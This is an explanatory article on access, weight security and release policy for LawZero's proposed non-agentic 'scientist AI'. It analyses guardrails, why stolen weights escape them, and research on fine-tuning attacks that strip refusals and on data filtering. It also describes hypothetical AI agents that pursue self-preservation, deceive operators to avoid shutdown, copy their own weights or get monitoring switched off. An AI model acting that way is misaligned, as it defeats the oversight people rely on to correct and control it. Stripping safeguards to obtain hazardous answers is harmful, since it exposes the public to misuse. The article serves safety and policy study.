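# Access, weight security and release policy for scientist AI

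## What a scientist AI is and where its safeguards sit

A scientist AI is a proposed AI system that explains data and gives probabilities for statements about the world, but has no goals of its own. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues set out the idea in February 2025. That June, Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to build it.

Scientist AI was proposed in response to the AI agents that the leading AI companies are now building, which plan and act in pursuit of goals. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, argue that agents can pick up goals nobody chose for them, such as keeping themselves running, and that a very capable agent with such goals could escape human control. They think an AI is dangerous in this way only if it combines intelligence, the ability to act on the world and the pursuit of goals. A scientist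 AI keeps the intelligence, but its only action is to return probabilities, and its designers intend the training to leave it without goals. They call such a system non-agentic.

None of this addresses the goals of the person asking. A pharmacologist and a poisoner can both use the same system to find out which compounds will block a receptor. Whether a poisoner gets that information depends on who may query the system, who holds the trained model and what its operators publish from it.

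### What it is for

Bengio and colleagues foresee three uses in their 2025 proposal, and LawZero's *Research* page still lists much the same ones. The first is as a tool for human scientists. The system forms competing theories from existing data, then proposes the experiments that would best distinguish between them. People carry out the experiments and feed the new data back in. The second use is as a guardrail for AI agents. Before an agent acts, the scientist AI estimates the probability that the action will cause harm, and software blocks the action if the estimate is too high. The third is AI safety research, above all the question of whether anyone can build a superintelligent agent safely. An untrusted agent asked to help with that question might supply code with a hidden back door, which a system without goals would have no reason to do.

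These uses require different levels of access. A guardrail could run inside a few companies' data centres without any outsider querying it. A research tool is of little use unless many scientists can query it, including in chemistry and biology, where some answers are dangerous. Both must be capable models. The 2025 proposal requires a guardrail to be at least as capable as the AI it checks, so a stolen guardrail would also be valuable to a thief.

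### A question on its way through the system

The 2025 design for a scientist AI combines a world model, which generates theories of cause and effect that could explain the data, with an inference machine, which answers questions by averaging over those theories. The design in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a Predictor to give probabilities, an Explainer to propose possible reasons, and a scaffold of ordinary code to decide what leaves the system. The world model is now implicit in the network that gives the probabilities, rather than a separate part. The generating part draws out the pieces of it needed to answer a question, according to LawZero's non-technical overview, *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026).

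One of the overview's own examples will do to show the parts at work: will a certain drug treat a certain lung disease?

Papers and web pages in the training data mostly record what somebody claimed, so LawZero plans to rewrite them as claims attributed to their sources, a step it calls contextualization. "The drug halves flare-ups" becomes "a trial report published in this journal and year contains the claim that the drug halves flare-ups". Only direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements go in as plain facts. The Predictor then has to use all the evidence, including how reliable each source has been, to estimate whether the drug really halves flare-ups.

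The Predictor is a neural network. Given a context x (patients with this disease, on this dose) and a statement y ("the drug halves flare-ups within a year"), it returns Q(y | x), its probability that y is true given x. What it has learned is stored in its weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts until the network's outputs fit the data. The weights are in effect a file, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model or change it by training it further.

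The designers want that number to be calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the statements the Predictor puts at 70% should turn out true. More exactly, they train it towards the Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from the data together with a starting preference for simple theories. Ten extra bits of description cut a theory's starting probability by a factor of about a thousand. Where two theories explain the evidence equally well, the Predictor should average over them instead of choosing one. It can still be wrong when the data are thin or misleading, and Bengio and colleagues call it "honest" only in the sense that nothing besides the evidence and the starting assumptions should affect its answer.

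The Predictor can answer from one pass through the network or with help from the Explainer, a second trained model that proposes statements relevant to the question. In the drug example, the Explainer might propose that the drug reaches the small airways in a sufficient dose. The Predictor then estimates how likely that statement is to be true. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it gives the statement a 70% probability, and the drug an 80% chance of success if the statement is true and 10% if it is false. The averaged answer is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.59. A real system would sample several sets of such statements and average over them. The user could see the statements as well as the 59%, and a working scientist may find the statements more valuable.

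The scaffold sits between the user and both networks. It sends queries to the Predictor, may call other tools, and decides what to release. Before the scaffold releases the 59% figure, its guardrail component queries the Predictor twice more, for the probability of a specified harm if the system releases this answer and the probability of that harm if it gives no answer. For the lung drug, the two probabilities should be nearly identical, so the scaffold releases the answer.

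### The guardrail rule

The harm, H, is an event that the designers choose and describe in ordinary language, such as a chemical attack that kills more than a hundred people. The guardrail measures changes in the probability of H in log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p, written logit(p), are the natural logarithm of the odds, p/(1−p). A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, and one in a million has log-odds of about −13.8.

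The log-odds scale reflects proportional changes in the probability of rare events. An answer that raises the chance of an attack from one in a million to two in a million adds only a millionth to the probability, but it adds 0.69 to the log-odds, as much as a rise from 50% to 67%.

The rule that Bengio and colleagues give in 2026 is to withhold the answer if releasing it, compared with abstaining, raises the predicted log-odds of H by at least a threshold α:

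logit Q(H | c, release q) − logit Q(H | c, abstain) ≥ α

Here q is the answer and c is the context that the scaffold supplies. The designers set both α and H. For a rare harm, an α of 0.1 would block any answer that raises the probability of that harm by more than about 0.1.

The guardrail depends heavily on those choices. Bengio and colleagues call the choice of H a very difficult normative question and leave it to others. The Predictor can allow for several readings of a vaguely worded H, but the guardrail does not check for harms that H omits. The rule also treats not answering as safe, which suits a question about nerve agents better than a doctor's urgent question about a patient. And α applies to one answer at a time, so risk that adds up over many queries must be handled separately.

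The context c normally contains the terms of the question and may contain a history of earlier questions. If it holds nothing about the person asking, the predicted harm is effectively an average over everyone who might plausibly be asking. Telling the scaffold that the question comes from a known vaccine laboratory changes c and can change the decision. The calculation can therefore use information about users, but somebody has to collect and check that information.

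### Training without a stake in the outcome

The claim that the design has no goals rests on what LawZero calls consequence-invariant training. Suppose a Predictor forecasts a run on a bank, depositors read the forecast, and the run happens. If training scored the forecast on the outcome, it would reward the forecast for having come true, and over many rounds it might favour forecasts that bring about what they predict. Consequence-invariant training forbids any such score. The training objective, the weight updates and the choice among saved versions of the model may depend only on a fixed set of data. What happens after deployment can enter a later training run only as another record to explain. In the formal version, exchanging possible futures that the starting assumptions treat as equally probable must leave the training process unchanged. The Predictor still learns to forecast the consequences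 of actions, including its own answers, since the guardrail would be useless otherwise, but training does not push it to favour one consequence over another.

Developers of chatbots commonly train them to refuse dangerous requests, which puts at least some of the protection against misuse into the weights. The 2026 paper rules out this training for a scientist AI, because rewarding a model for withholding an answer that would lead to harm rewards it for consequences. This applies even where the preferred consequence is simply that H does not happen. Protection against harm must therefore come entirely from the guardrail and the scaffold. Only the scaffold can return "no prediction". The Predictor always returns a number, and anyone who holds the weights can run it without the scaffold.

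### Misalignment, misuse and the scope of the safety case

The 2026 safety case is about misalignment, which is harm that comes from a model's own goals, as when a system deceives its operators to avoid being shut down. Misuse is harm that comes from the goals of a person using the model.

The theorem puts an upper bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor. A Predictor counts as dangerous if, even behind the guardrail, it raises the log-odds of H by more than a set limit over its whole period of use. The bound is the product of two quantities. The first is the largest share of dangerous Predictors, before training, among Predictors with a similar error on the training objective. The second is the factor by which training could increase that share. Nobody can compute either directly, but Bengio and colleagues argue that both should be small, because a Predictor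 that caused serious harm would have to underestimate danger on many separate questions in a coordinated way. In their example, a mental-health chatbot causes serious harm only if its guardrail fails on 100 occasions with each of 100 users. If one Predictor in a hundred made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10 to the power of −20,000. They add that the 1% is illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence.

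That argument does not cover misuse, because a person with bad intentions can do harm with accurate, well-calibrated answers from the Predictor, for example about which mutation helps a virus to spread. Bengio and colleagues therefore exclude deliberate human misuse from their guarantee, along with agents that somebody builds on top of the Predictor, attacks by specially crafted queries, and honest mistakes that come from too little data or computing power. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the public statement announcing the paper on 2 July, repeats the exclusions for misuse, one-off mistakes and larger agentic systems. It adds that LawZero is now researching agentic extensions.

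In 2025 Bengio and colleagues had already described two ways a user could misuse a scientist AI. A user could ask for help designing a bioweapon or tailoring propaganda to sway an election. A user could also turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to reach some goal, carrying out each answer, and feeding the results back in as new context. The group proposed guardrails, security around the system and regulation, and stressed that technical measures would not be enough by themselves.

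LawZero is nonetheless fairly hopeful about opening a scientist AI to the public. Fornasiere and colleagues write that access will have to be restricted and regulated, but suggest that two limits on users may suffice. Users could phrase questions only in the factual form that contextualization reserves for known information, and they could not ask how agents would behave, for example what an expert chemist would do to synthesize LSD. Another copy of the system would filter out such questions and any others likely to cause significant harm.

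The limits would make it harder to get a plan of action from an imagined expert. They do much less against factual questions, such as whether a given reaction yields a given compound, where protection depends entirely on the harm filter. Fornasiere and colleagues report no test of the scheme, so for now it is a design idea. It would also restrict only people who use the system through its interface.

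### What exists so far

No full scientist AI exists. The 2026 paper presents a mathematical argument without a trained system, and it sets out requirements for contextualization but no finished algorithm. On 27 July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from the chipmaker Nvidia for training and evaluating core components at scale. The most recent account, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in Canada on 10 November 2026, reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. The system will first be used to check the actions of other companies' models.

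Those first products may differ considerably from the system in the safety case. The 2025 plan was to make an early guardrail by further training an existing language model, and to train a full scientist AI from scratch later. The 2026 argument assumes a Predictor that has learned only from contextualized data and did not start as a language model. If LawZero keeps to the 2025 plan, its first guardrail will not meet the conditions of LawZero's theorem.

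Evidence about access therefore has to come from systems that people already use: language models, and biological models, which learn from DNA or protein sequences much as language models learn from text. Much of this evidence should apply to a Predictor, which would also be a neural network with weights that a thief could copy. Bengio and colleagues also argue that a good Predictor would hold enough information to recover the next-word probabilities of an ordinary language model. Findings about refusals transfer less well, because attackers remove a language model's refusals by undoing some of its training, and a Predictor would not have had that training.

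## Why non-agency does not protect stolen or released weights

The safety case for a scientist AI concerns goals that might arise inside the model. People who steal its weights, or download them after a public release, bring goals of their own. The argument that non-agency gives no protection against them is short:

1. Non-agency describes where a system's goals come from. It sets no limit on what a user may want.
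2. The guardrail, the choice of the harm H and the threshold α belong to the scaffold, which is separate from the weights.
3. Whoever holds the weights writes the scaffold.

Anyone who holds the weights can therefore get honest answers with no guardrail. The designers accept most of this. There is more room for disagreement about how much a thief would gain and how much non-agency still helps once the weights are stolen or released.

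### From the premises to the conclusion

After Bengio published a first version of the idea in May 2023, *Annotated reply to Bengio's AI Scientists Safe and Useful AI*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, objected that an AI that is only a tool can still do a lot of harm in the hands of people with poor ethics. In an interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin recorded in April 2026, Bengio likewise limited his mathematical guarantee to what the AI might do "of its own accord", which leaves out what people might use it to do.

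The second premise needs some care because the guardrail's estimates of harm come from the weights. Bengio and colleagues require training to emphasize questions about H so that the Predictor answers them well. But the weights do not contain the rule for acting on those estimates. The description of H, the number α and the instruction to withhold an answer are text and code in the scaffold. Someone who wants H to happen could use the same estimates to pursue it. Bengio and colleagues say they do not intend to deploy the Predictor without a guardrail, because that "could lead to misuse".

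On the developer's own servers, users can reach the Predictor only through the scaffold, so the scaffold is binding. Its every choice is supposed to follow explicit, audited criteria, and a regulator could hold the developer to that. Someone with a copy of the weights can run it on another machine under whatever code they write. The simplest such code passes in a question and prints the number that comes out. Bengio told Wiblin that somebody who wanted to see AIs replace humanity "could just remove the guardrail", but a copy of the bare weights doesn't include one in the first place.

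People who download published weights have the same technical control over them as a thief would, but publication gives the weights to everyone at once. A licence could require them to keep the guardrail, and many would comply, but those planning an attack presumably would not.

### Why the safety theorem does not cover a thief

The 2026 theorem might seem to limit what a stolen Predictor could do. It does not, and the reason lies in how Bengio and colleagues define a dangerous Predictor. For a Predictor Q, they measure the added risk over the whole period of use roughly as follows:

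a(Q) = logit P(H | the system gives Q's guarded answers) − logit P(H | the system never answers)

P is the ideal posterior and the target of training. A negative result counts as zero. The theorem bounds the probability that training produces a Q with a(Q) above the set limit.

The first term assumes that the guardrail is in place. The probability in the theorem comes from randomness in training, such as the initial weights and the order of the data, so it does not cover what people later do with the trained weights.

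For a thief, the relevant quantity would be a different one:

b(Q) = logit P(H | the thief uses Q without a guardrail) − logit P(H | the thief has no copy)

The theorem does not bound b(Q), which can be far larger than a(Q) for the same Predictor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a certain attack is one in a million. Guarded answers raise it to 1.1 in a million, and a thief's copy raises it to one in ten thousand. Then a(Q) is about 0.1 and b(Q) is about 4.6.

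Better training would not close that gap. A perfectly trained Predictor would return exactly the probabilities in P. Bengio and colleagues add the assumption that such a Predictor would be safe enough behind its guardrail, and they say developers must check this for each deployment. They do not assume that it would be safe without a guardrail, and that assumption seems hard to justify.

The argument that dangerous Predictors are rare also depends on the guardrail. A dangerous Predictor needs to make many coordinated errors only to get past the guardrail, so without one it needs no errors. A thief can do harm with correct answers, which training is meant to produce. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues said an advantage of the design was that more computing power would make a scientist AI both safer and more accurate. That holds for misalignment, but greater accuracy also makes a stolen copy more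 useful to the thief.

A theft could even loosen the guardrail on the original system, because any harm the thief could do regardless appears on both sides of the guardrail's comparison. For example, an answer might add one in a million to the probability of H. If the background probability is also one in a million, the answer raises the log-odds by 0.69, and a guardrail with α set at 0.1 blocks it. If the theft has raised the background probability to one in ten thousand, and the Predictor's context includes this, the same answer raises the log-odds by only 0.01, and the guardrail releases it. This makes some sense because the thief can already get the answer, but other dangerous people cannot, so the operators would probably have to lower α or redefine H after a theft.

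### One set of weights in three hands

A thought experiment helps separate what the weights do from what surrounds them. Suppose someone asks a trained Predictor whether a certain mutation would help a respiratory virus spread, and it outputs a probability of 80%. The figures here are invented.

First, a vaccine laboratory asks through the developer's interface. The developer has verified the laboratory's identity, and the scaffold includes this in the context. The guardrail estimates that giving this laboratory the answer would raise the chance of a deliberate outbreak from one in a million to 1.05 in a million. That adds about 0.05 to the log-odds, below an α of 0.1, so the laboratory receives the prediction of 80%. If the context had contained nothing about who was asking, the estimate might have been 1.3 in a million, which would have added 0.26, and the laboratory would have received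 no prediction. The developer can also cut off the laboratory's access later if something looks wrong.

Next, a thief runs a copy of the weights and asks the same question. The answer is again 80%, because the weights and the question are the same. No guardrail compares the risk of answering with the risk of withholding the answer, so the thief can also get answers that would have been withheld even from the laboratory. The developer has no record of the query and no way to recall the copy. The Predictor is still as non-agentic as its designers intended, since it only returns a number, but the thief decides what to do with that number.

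Finally, a thief builds a system that feeds the Predictor's answers, along with new observations, back into further queries. In the 2025 account, an agent needs a lasting memory to keep track of its goal. The Predictor alone has none. It treats every query afresh and gives the same result each time the same query is repeated. In the thief's system, the weights provide the intelligence, and the thief and the surrounding code add the goal, the memory and the means of acting.

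Bengio and colleagues warned of this conversion into an agent in 2025. They avoid it themselves for safety reasons, but write that bad actors could do it for military or economic purposes, and that this could lead to a loss of human control. A user might even do it inadvertently.

A thief could cause a loss of control by accident. A plan for reaching a difficult goal may well include acquiring resources or avoiding shutdown, whoever chose the goal. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that these risks could return if people ask a scientist AI for plans of action, even though nobody trained it to seek rewards. Choosing the plans most likely to succeed may resemble reward-seeking closely enough to cause the same problems. If a goal is hard to reach within the safety instructions, the plans that appear to satisfy both may be those that exploit a loophole in the instructions.

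The designers say hostile actors could turn a non-agentic AI into a rogue system. They give this as one reason for eventually building a safe superintelligent agent, which people may need to defend themselves against such a system. They expect regulations and treaties to reduce this danger but not remove it.

LawZero itself intends to build agents from its Predictor, which Bengio describes in his 80,000 Hours interview with Wiblin as a "non-agentic foundation" for an agent with similar guarantees. Those guarantees would come from training the agent in a particular way. An agent built from stolen weights would lack them unless the thief did the same training, which a thief in a hurry has little reason to do.

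### What a thief would still need

Stolen weights are of limited use without the specialised hardware needed to run a large model and the knowledge to use it well, but these requirements provide less protection than they might seem to.

Someone who stole a scientist AI's finished weights would pay only to run them, and would avoid the larger expense of training. According to the summary of Wiblin's interview, training a scientist AI at the scale of today's leading models would cost billions of dollars, when LawZero had raised about $35 million. A government or a well-funded criminal group could easily afford to run the stolen model. A lone attacker might struggle to run a very large one, but could keep the weights and run them later, as hardware gets cheaper.

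A thief who took only the Predictor would have a weaker system than LawZero's. Bengio and colleagues note that without the Explainer, the Predictor's quick answers may be incoherent and may fail on unfamiliar questions. New documents also have to be contextualized before the Predictor can use them. It would be unwise to rely on this, because a developer may well store both networks in the same place, and a public release meant to be useful would probably include the whole system.

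Expertise is a more serious obstacle. The Predictor gives probabilities for statements, so the user has to know which statements to ask about. Unlike a trained chemist, many people would not know this. The Explainer lowers this barrier by proposing relevant statements. But even an expert who gets good answers has to obtain materials and equipment and do the physical work, where many plans fail.

These obstacles may greatly reduce the harm from a theft, but they would do so for any stolen model of similar size and ability, with or without goals. They are therefore not an argument for non-agency in particular.

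### Whether honesty makes a theft worse

Losing an honest model's weights is also arguably worse than losing a dishonest model's. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) makes a similar case about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people at practically all intellectual work. It argues that to use such an AI for a planned crime or a seizure of power, its operators must be able to rely on it to do what they want, which they cannot do if its goals differ from theirs. Success at alignment would therefore reduce the risk that the AI takes over but increase the risk that people misuse it.

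Their argument assumes an AI that pursues goals, so it does not apply directly to a scientist AI, which has no goals to align. The importance of reliability does carry over. An agent is reliable if it does what its operator wants, while a Predictor is reliable if its probabilities are right, which is the aim of LawZero's whole design.

Suppose a plan depends on ten answers all being correct, and that errors are independent. If each answer has a 90% chance of being correct, there is about a 35% chance that all ten are. At 99% per answer, that rises to about 90%. Calibration also helps by showing the user which answers are doubtful and need checking. With a model that sometimes lies, the user gets no such warning and might discover a false answer only when the plan fails.

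This is a fair argument against treating honesty as a safeguard, but a poor reason to prefer a deceptive model. A model that deceives thieves would probably deceive scientists too, and nobody knows how to make one that deceives only thieves. A thief who runs a deceptive agent may also lose control of it, with consequences for everyone else. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think the conflict is avoidable in principle, because some approaches to alignment could leave the risk of misuse unchanged. They also think the size of the trade-off depends on context and has to be studied empirically. There is no scientist AI to study yet, so we can only guess how much more useful an honest Predictor would be to a thief than a deceptive one, though it seems very unlikely to be less useful.

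Bengio told Wiblin that he now thinks a small group using AI to establish a worldwide dictatorship is probably more likely than a loss of control, because he has come to see a way to prevent unintended loss of control. He concluded that technical safety is not sufficient, and called for international agreements on misuse and on who holds power over AI.

### What non-agency still protects against

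Non-agency does reduce one important risk after a theft, that the stolen model acts on its own aims. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues described how an agent bent on preserving itself might make as many copies of itself as the available computers allow, deceive people about its intentions and try to become independent of humans. A criminal who stole such an agent could set off a disaster that neither the criminal nor the developer wanted. A Predictor that works as intended would do none of this, because it is an idle file between queries and has no reason to mislead the thief or get itself copied elsewhere.

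Non-agency should help somewhat before a theft. The harms that Bengio and colleagues discuss include an AI copying its weights to an outside server or persuading its operators to switch off monitoring. If the Predictor has no goals, the developer has less reason to worry that it will help leak its own weights, although human insiders and outside hackers remain threats.

How much this helps depends on whether training really produces a model without goals. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, suggests in passing that enough intelligence can lead to the other ingredients of agency "trivially". If so, even a thief who only asked questions might be running a model with goals. Bengio and colleagues point to their consequence-invariant training as a safeguard against this kind of problem. They concede that a goal-seeking process could in principle be hidden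 in the weights, giving sensible explanations while distorting the answers that matter for safety, but they expect training to penalise the errors this would require.

That reasoning is partly about how training works, so it still partly holds if the weights are stolen or released. But the formal bound applies only when the model runs behind the guardrail.

The protection also lasts only while the weights are unchanged. Bengio and colleagues note that training the Predictor further on the results of its own actions in the world would bring back the pressure towards goals that their design removes. The developer can avoid such training but cannot stop somebody else from doing it to a copy. As the third case showed, building an agent around unchanged weights also brings back much of the danger, even if the Predictor itself still has no aims.

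Non-agency therefore protects against harm that begins with goals the model acquired in training, as long as the training works as intended and nobody later retrains the model or builds an agent around it. People can still cause harm in pursuit of their own goals, by asking the Predictor for facts or using it to run an agent. To prevent this, a developer has to keep the weights from people who would misuse them, or find a protection that is part of the weights and hard to remove.

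## Whether protection can be built into the weights

A developer cannot make a thief run the guardrail, but it may be able to train a model whose weights are less dangerous without it. Developers of language models have tried three methods. The first is to train a finished model to refuse dangerous requests, which leaves the knowledge in the weights but stops the model from giving it out. The second is to add training meant to make such safeguards survive later changes to the weights, a property called tamper resistance. The third is to leave hazardous documents out of the training data, so that the model never learns their contents.

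None of these protections is permanent. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), a survey co-authored by Bengio, accepts that enough further training on enough data will undo any model's safeguards. Safeguards in the weights can only make misuse harder, so they should be judged by how much difficulty they add.

### Refusal and tamper resistance

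Refusals built into a model's weights seem to give very little protection against tampering. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) attacked 21 language models with openly published weights in nine ways, most of them forms of fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. They scored each model from 0 to 1 on how fully and convincingly it complied with harmful requests. They counted only attacks that lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge by at most 10%, because a model that has lost its abilities is of little use to an attacker. Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. Most of the models were small, with up to eight billion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights), but a model with 70 billion resisted no better and reached 0.93. Even fine-tuning on harmless data weakened the refusals.

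Five of the 21 models had defences against tampering. The most effective one lowered the worst score by 0.12, but the defended model got only about 18% on the general-knowledge test before any attack, compared with about 45% for the undefended version. Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves. One of them, tuned against a short attack with little harmful data, cut one model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. Against a full-strength attack, every model with a tuned defence still scored 0.82 or higher. These defences might stop a careless attacker, but probably not someone determined enough to steal the weights.

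According to Casper and colleagues, developers of these defences commonly say that their models withstand fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but when other researchers test the same kinds of defence, the best hold for only several hundred training steps.

OpenAI ran a more demanding test on gpt-oss, a model whose weights it published in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with technical skill and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. After further training, the model almost never refused unsafe requests and kept its general abilities. On one set of questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the modified model scored above the expert baseline of about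 20%.

OpenAI released the model anyway, partly because even the modified version was not capable enough to cause great concern. It did worse than o3, an earlier OpenAI model, on all but one of the company's own biology tests, and about as well as o3 on tests by the nonprofit SecureBio. In simulated computer networks it completed no attacks without hints. An internal safety group concluded that the modified model stayed below OpenAI's "High" level of risk, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating a known threat (*gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, 2025). The refusals played no part in that conclusion. The same argument would not work for long for a scientist AI, which has to be very capable to do its job, and Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might reach the High level if progress continued.

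Some proposals would control where the weights can run without changing their contents. A developer could tie the model to particular secure hardware, or release it in an encrypted form that works only on inputs that the developer alone can encrypt. Casper and colleagues think either could be useful only in niche cases. Existing versions of such encryption methods can handle models with tens of millions of parameters, but the smallest models in TamperBench have about 600 million. Hardware locking needs specialised equipment that many developers could not afford.

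### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

Filtering has done much better. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some with documents related to biological threats and some without. A keyword list flagged about 8% to 9% of the documents as suspect. The strictest filter removed all of them, while a milder one used a small classifier to put the harmless ones back in the last stage of training. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

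To avoid working with real weapons knowledge, *Deep Ignorance* tested models trained on filtered data with public questions about related but fairly harmless biology. The filtered models did about as well as chance when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, and their abilities outside biology did not measurably suffer. They also held up through 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text about biological threats, more than ten times what the best refusal-style defences withstood. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid those defences but taught the filtered models nothing about the missing subject.

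This is still modest in absolute terms, as O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge. Their attacks took about 17 hours on two chips, and anyone who can run a hundred steps can run many more at little extra cost. The team expects good training data to be harder to get than computing power. The documents and questions used in the attacks had cost other researchers more than $200,000 to assemble, and truly dangerous material should be harder to collect. That might stop a lone attacker but would hardly hinder a government, and Casper and colleagues consider it unclear whether the need for data is much of an obstacle at all.

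It is also uncertain how well filtering works in the largest models. OpenAI used about half the usual amount of some biology data for gpt-oss, and Wallace and colleagues found no substantial effect when they compared it with a similar model trained on the full amount. Halving the data is a much weaker measure than removing it, so this result may be weak evidence about a strict filter. Wallace and colleagues did not test what an attacker could gain by training the model on the documents that OpenAI had filtered out altogether.

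Research from 2026 is more encouraging about filtering in larger models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens, because filtering whole documents also removes a lot of good text. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), their filtering reduced performance in the unwanted subject more in larger models. But the largest model had 1.8 billion parameters, far fewer than a useful scientist AI is likely to need.

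How well filtering works also depends on the subject being filtered out. Casper and colleagues conclude from the studies so far that filtering gives fairly durable protection when it removes a whole field of science or engineering, but not when it removes only a narrow scientific topic. It also works poorly against general tendencies, such as rudeness or a willingness to help with crimes, which a model can show without precise knowledge. Offensive and defensive computer security overlap so much that it is unclear whether a filter could separate them.

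Among models trained directly on biological sequences, the best-known case is Evo 2, a DNA model whose developers left certain viral genomes out of its training data. Researchers showed in 2025 that fine-tuning it on the missing genomes can improve some of its dual-use abilities, meaning those with both beneficial and harmful uses, so the omission is at least partly reversible. How much the omission had limited those abilities is still unknown, because there is no version of Evo 2 trained with those genomes for comparison. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* provides such a comparison for protein models by training models of several sizes on data with different amounts of filtering, then measuring the computing power needed to restore the abilities each has lost.

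A filtered model can also use information it never learned if someone supplies it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers and gave the models the relevant summary with each question. The filtered models answered well. A technique called circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous subjects, prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right text could also read it without a model. That is somewhat reassuring for a single paper, but less so if the model can combine hundreds of papers that the attacker could not understand.

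### Controlling the data themselves

Much of what a thief would need to undo a filter is the material it removed. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, Science, February 2026) proposes restricting access to the most dangerous data. Its Biosecurity Data Levels would sort biological datasets into five tiers, from BDL-0 to BDL-4, according to how much they could help AI models gain worrying abilities. The scheme borrows from the biosafety levels that laboratories use for handling pathogens. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports that the proposal would keep most biological data open and protect a narrow band that materially increases the potential for misuse.

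Restricting access to the data has an advantage over any safeguard that a developer builds into its own model. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) note in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* that competent models need training data, so restricting it also affects developers who would never filter anything voluntarily. Restriction would also make it harder to retrain a stolen model or to give it the missing papers to read. It works best for unreleased data, because nobody can recall copies already on the internet.

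Restricting data could slow urgent research. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a University of Virginia blog post that otherwise praises the proposal, asks how it would have worked at the start of the pandemic. In an outbreak, vaccine developers need data on the new pathogen within days, and the higher tiers may cover that kind of data. A workable scheme would need a fast way to release data in an emergency, without making release so easy that the restrictions have little effect the rest of the time.

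If data levels were used for a scientist AI, a Predictor trained on restricted data would still absorb much of what they contain, so it would make little sense to restrict the data and then publish the weights.

### Why a scientist AI is harder to protect

Trained refusal is a poor fit for a scientist AI, quite apart from how easily attackers remove it. Consequence-invariant training already forbids rewarding the Predictor for avoiding harm. A developer might try to get round this by penalising answers on a forbidden topic, whatever their consequences, but that would break another of the design's rules. Bengio and colleagues require a training objective J that reaches its minimum of zero only when the Predictor Q equals the ideal posterior P. Suppose the developer adds a penalty R for informative answers about nerve agents:

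J′(Q) = J(Q) + λR(Q)

P gives informative answers, so it now has a positive score. If the weight λ is large enough, a Predictor that returns 50% for every question about nerve agents but otherwise agrees with P scores better than P. Training would then push the Predictor toward false probabilities. The guardrail would also be less accurate, because its estimates of the chance of a nerve agent attack depend on the same knowledge.

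Teaching the model falsehoods would be worse still. O'Brien and colleagues added documents with deliberately wrong information about biological threats to their language models' training data. This brought no clear benefit over filtering alone and often improved the models' scores on the dangerous subject. In a scientist AI, such documents would also put deliberately false evidence into the data it learns from.

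Tamper resistance adds little protection to a Predictor, because a thief can get dangerous answers without modifying it. At best, it might make a stolen Predictor harder to retrain into a system with goals, but results from language models give little reason to expect much benefit even there.

The remaining option is to keep the Predictor ignorant by filtering its training data. A filtered Predictor could still be honest, in that it would give the right probabilities for the data it had, but it would have to estimate harm with little data on the most harmful things. In an example with invented numbers, an AI agent in a laboratory tries to order a piece of DNA, and a scientist AI has to check the order. A Predictor trained on everything identifies the sequence as part of a dangerous virus and estimates that the order would raise the chance of an attack from one in a million to three in a million.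 The log-odds rise by 1.1, far above an α of 0.1, so the software blocks the order. A filtered Predictor has no data on the virus and gives only a 2% probability that the sequence is dangerous. Its estimate with the order is 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 3 = 1.04 in a million. The log-odds rise by only 0.04, so the software allows the order.

Setting α at 0.03 would stop this order, but it would also stop harmless orders for any sequence that looked equally unfamiliar, because the filtered Predictor cannot distinguish them from this one.

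The problem is smaller when the guardrail checks the Predictor's own answers. If the Predictor knows nothing about a virus, its answers about that virus are of little use to an attacker, so a guardrail that misses the danger does less damage. A filter is dangerous when it removes the connection between a fact and a harm but leaves the fact. Filtering out texts about chemical weapons could easily do this, since ordinary chemistry textbooks would remain. The Predictor could then answer correctly that a certain reaction works, without the guardrail detecting that the product is a poison.

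The safety theorem would not catch this failure. It measures the harm from a Predictor by the probabilities in P, which depends on the training data. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not settle whether those data contain enough information to recognise the relevant hazards. If a filter removes a hazard from the data, P may not reflect it either, so a system could meet the theorem's limit on added risk and still do a lot of real harm. Filtering is also hard to reconcile with their requirements that the data become ever more informative about how the world works and that the choice of data be purely a matter of evidence.

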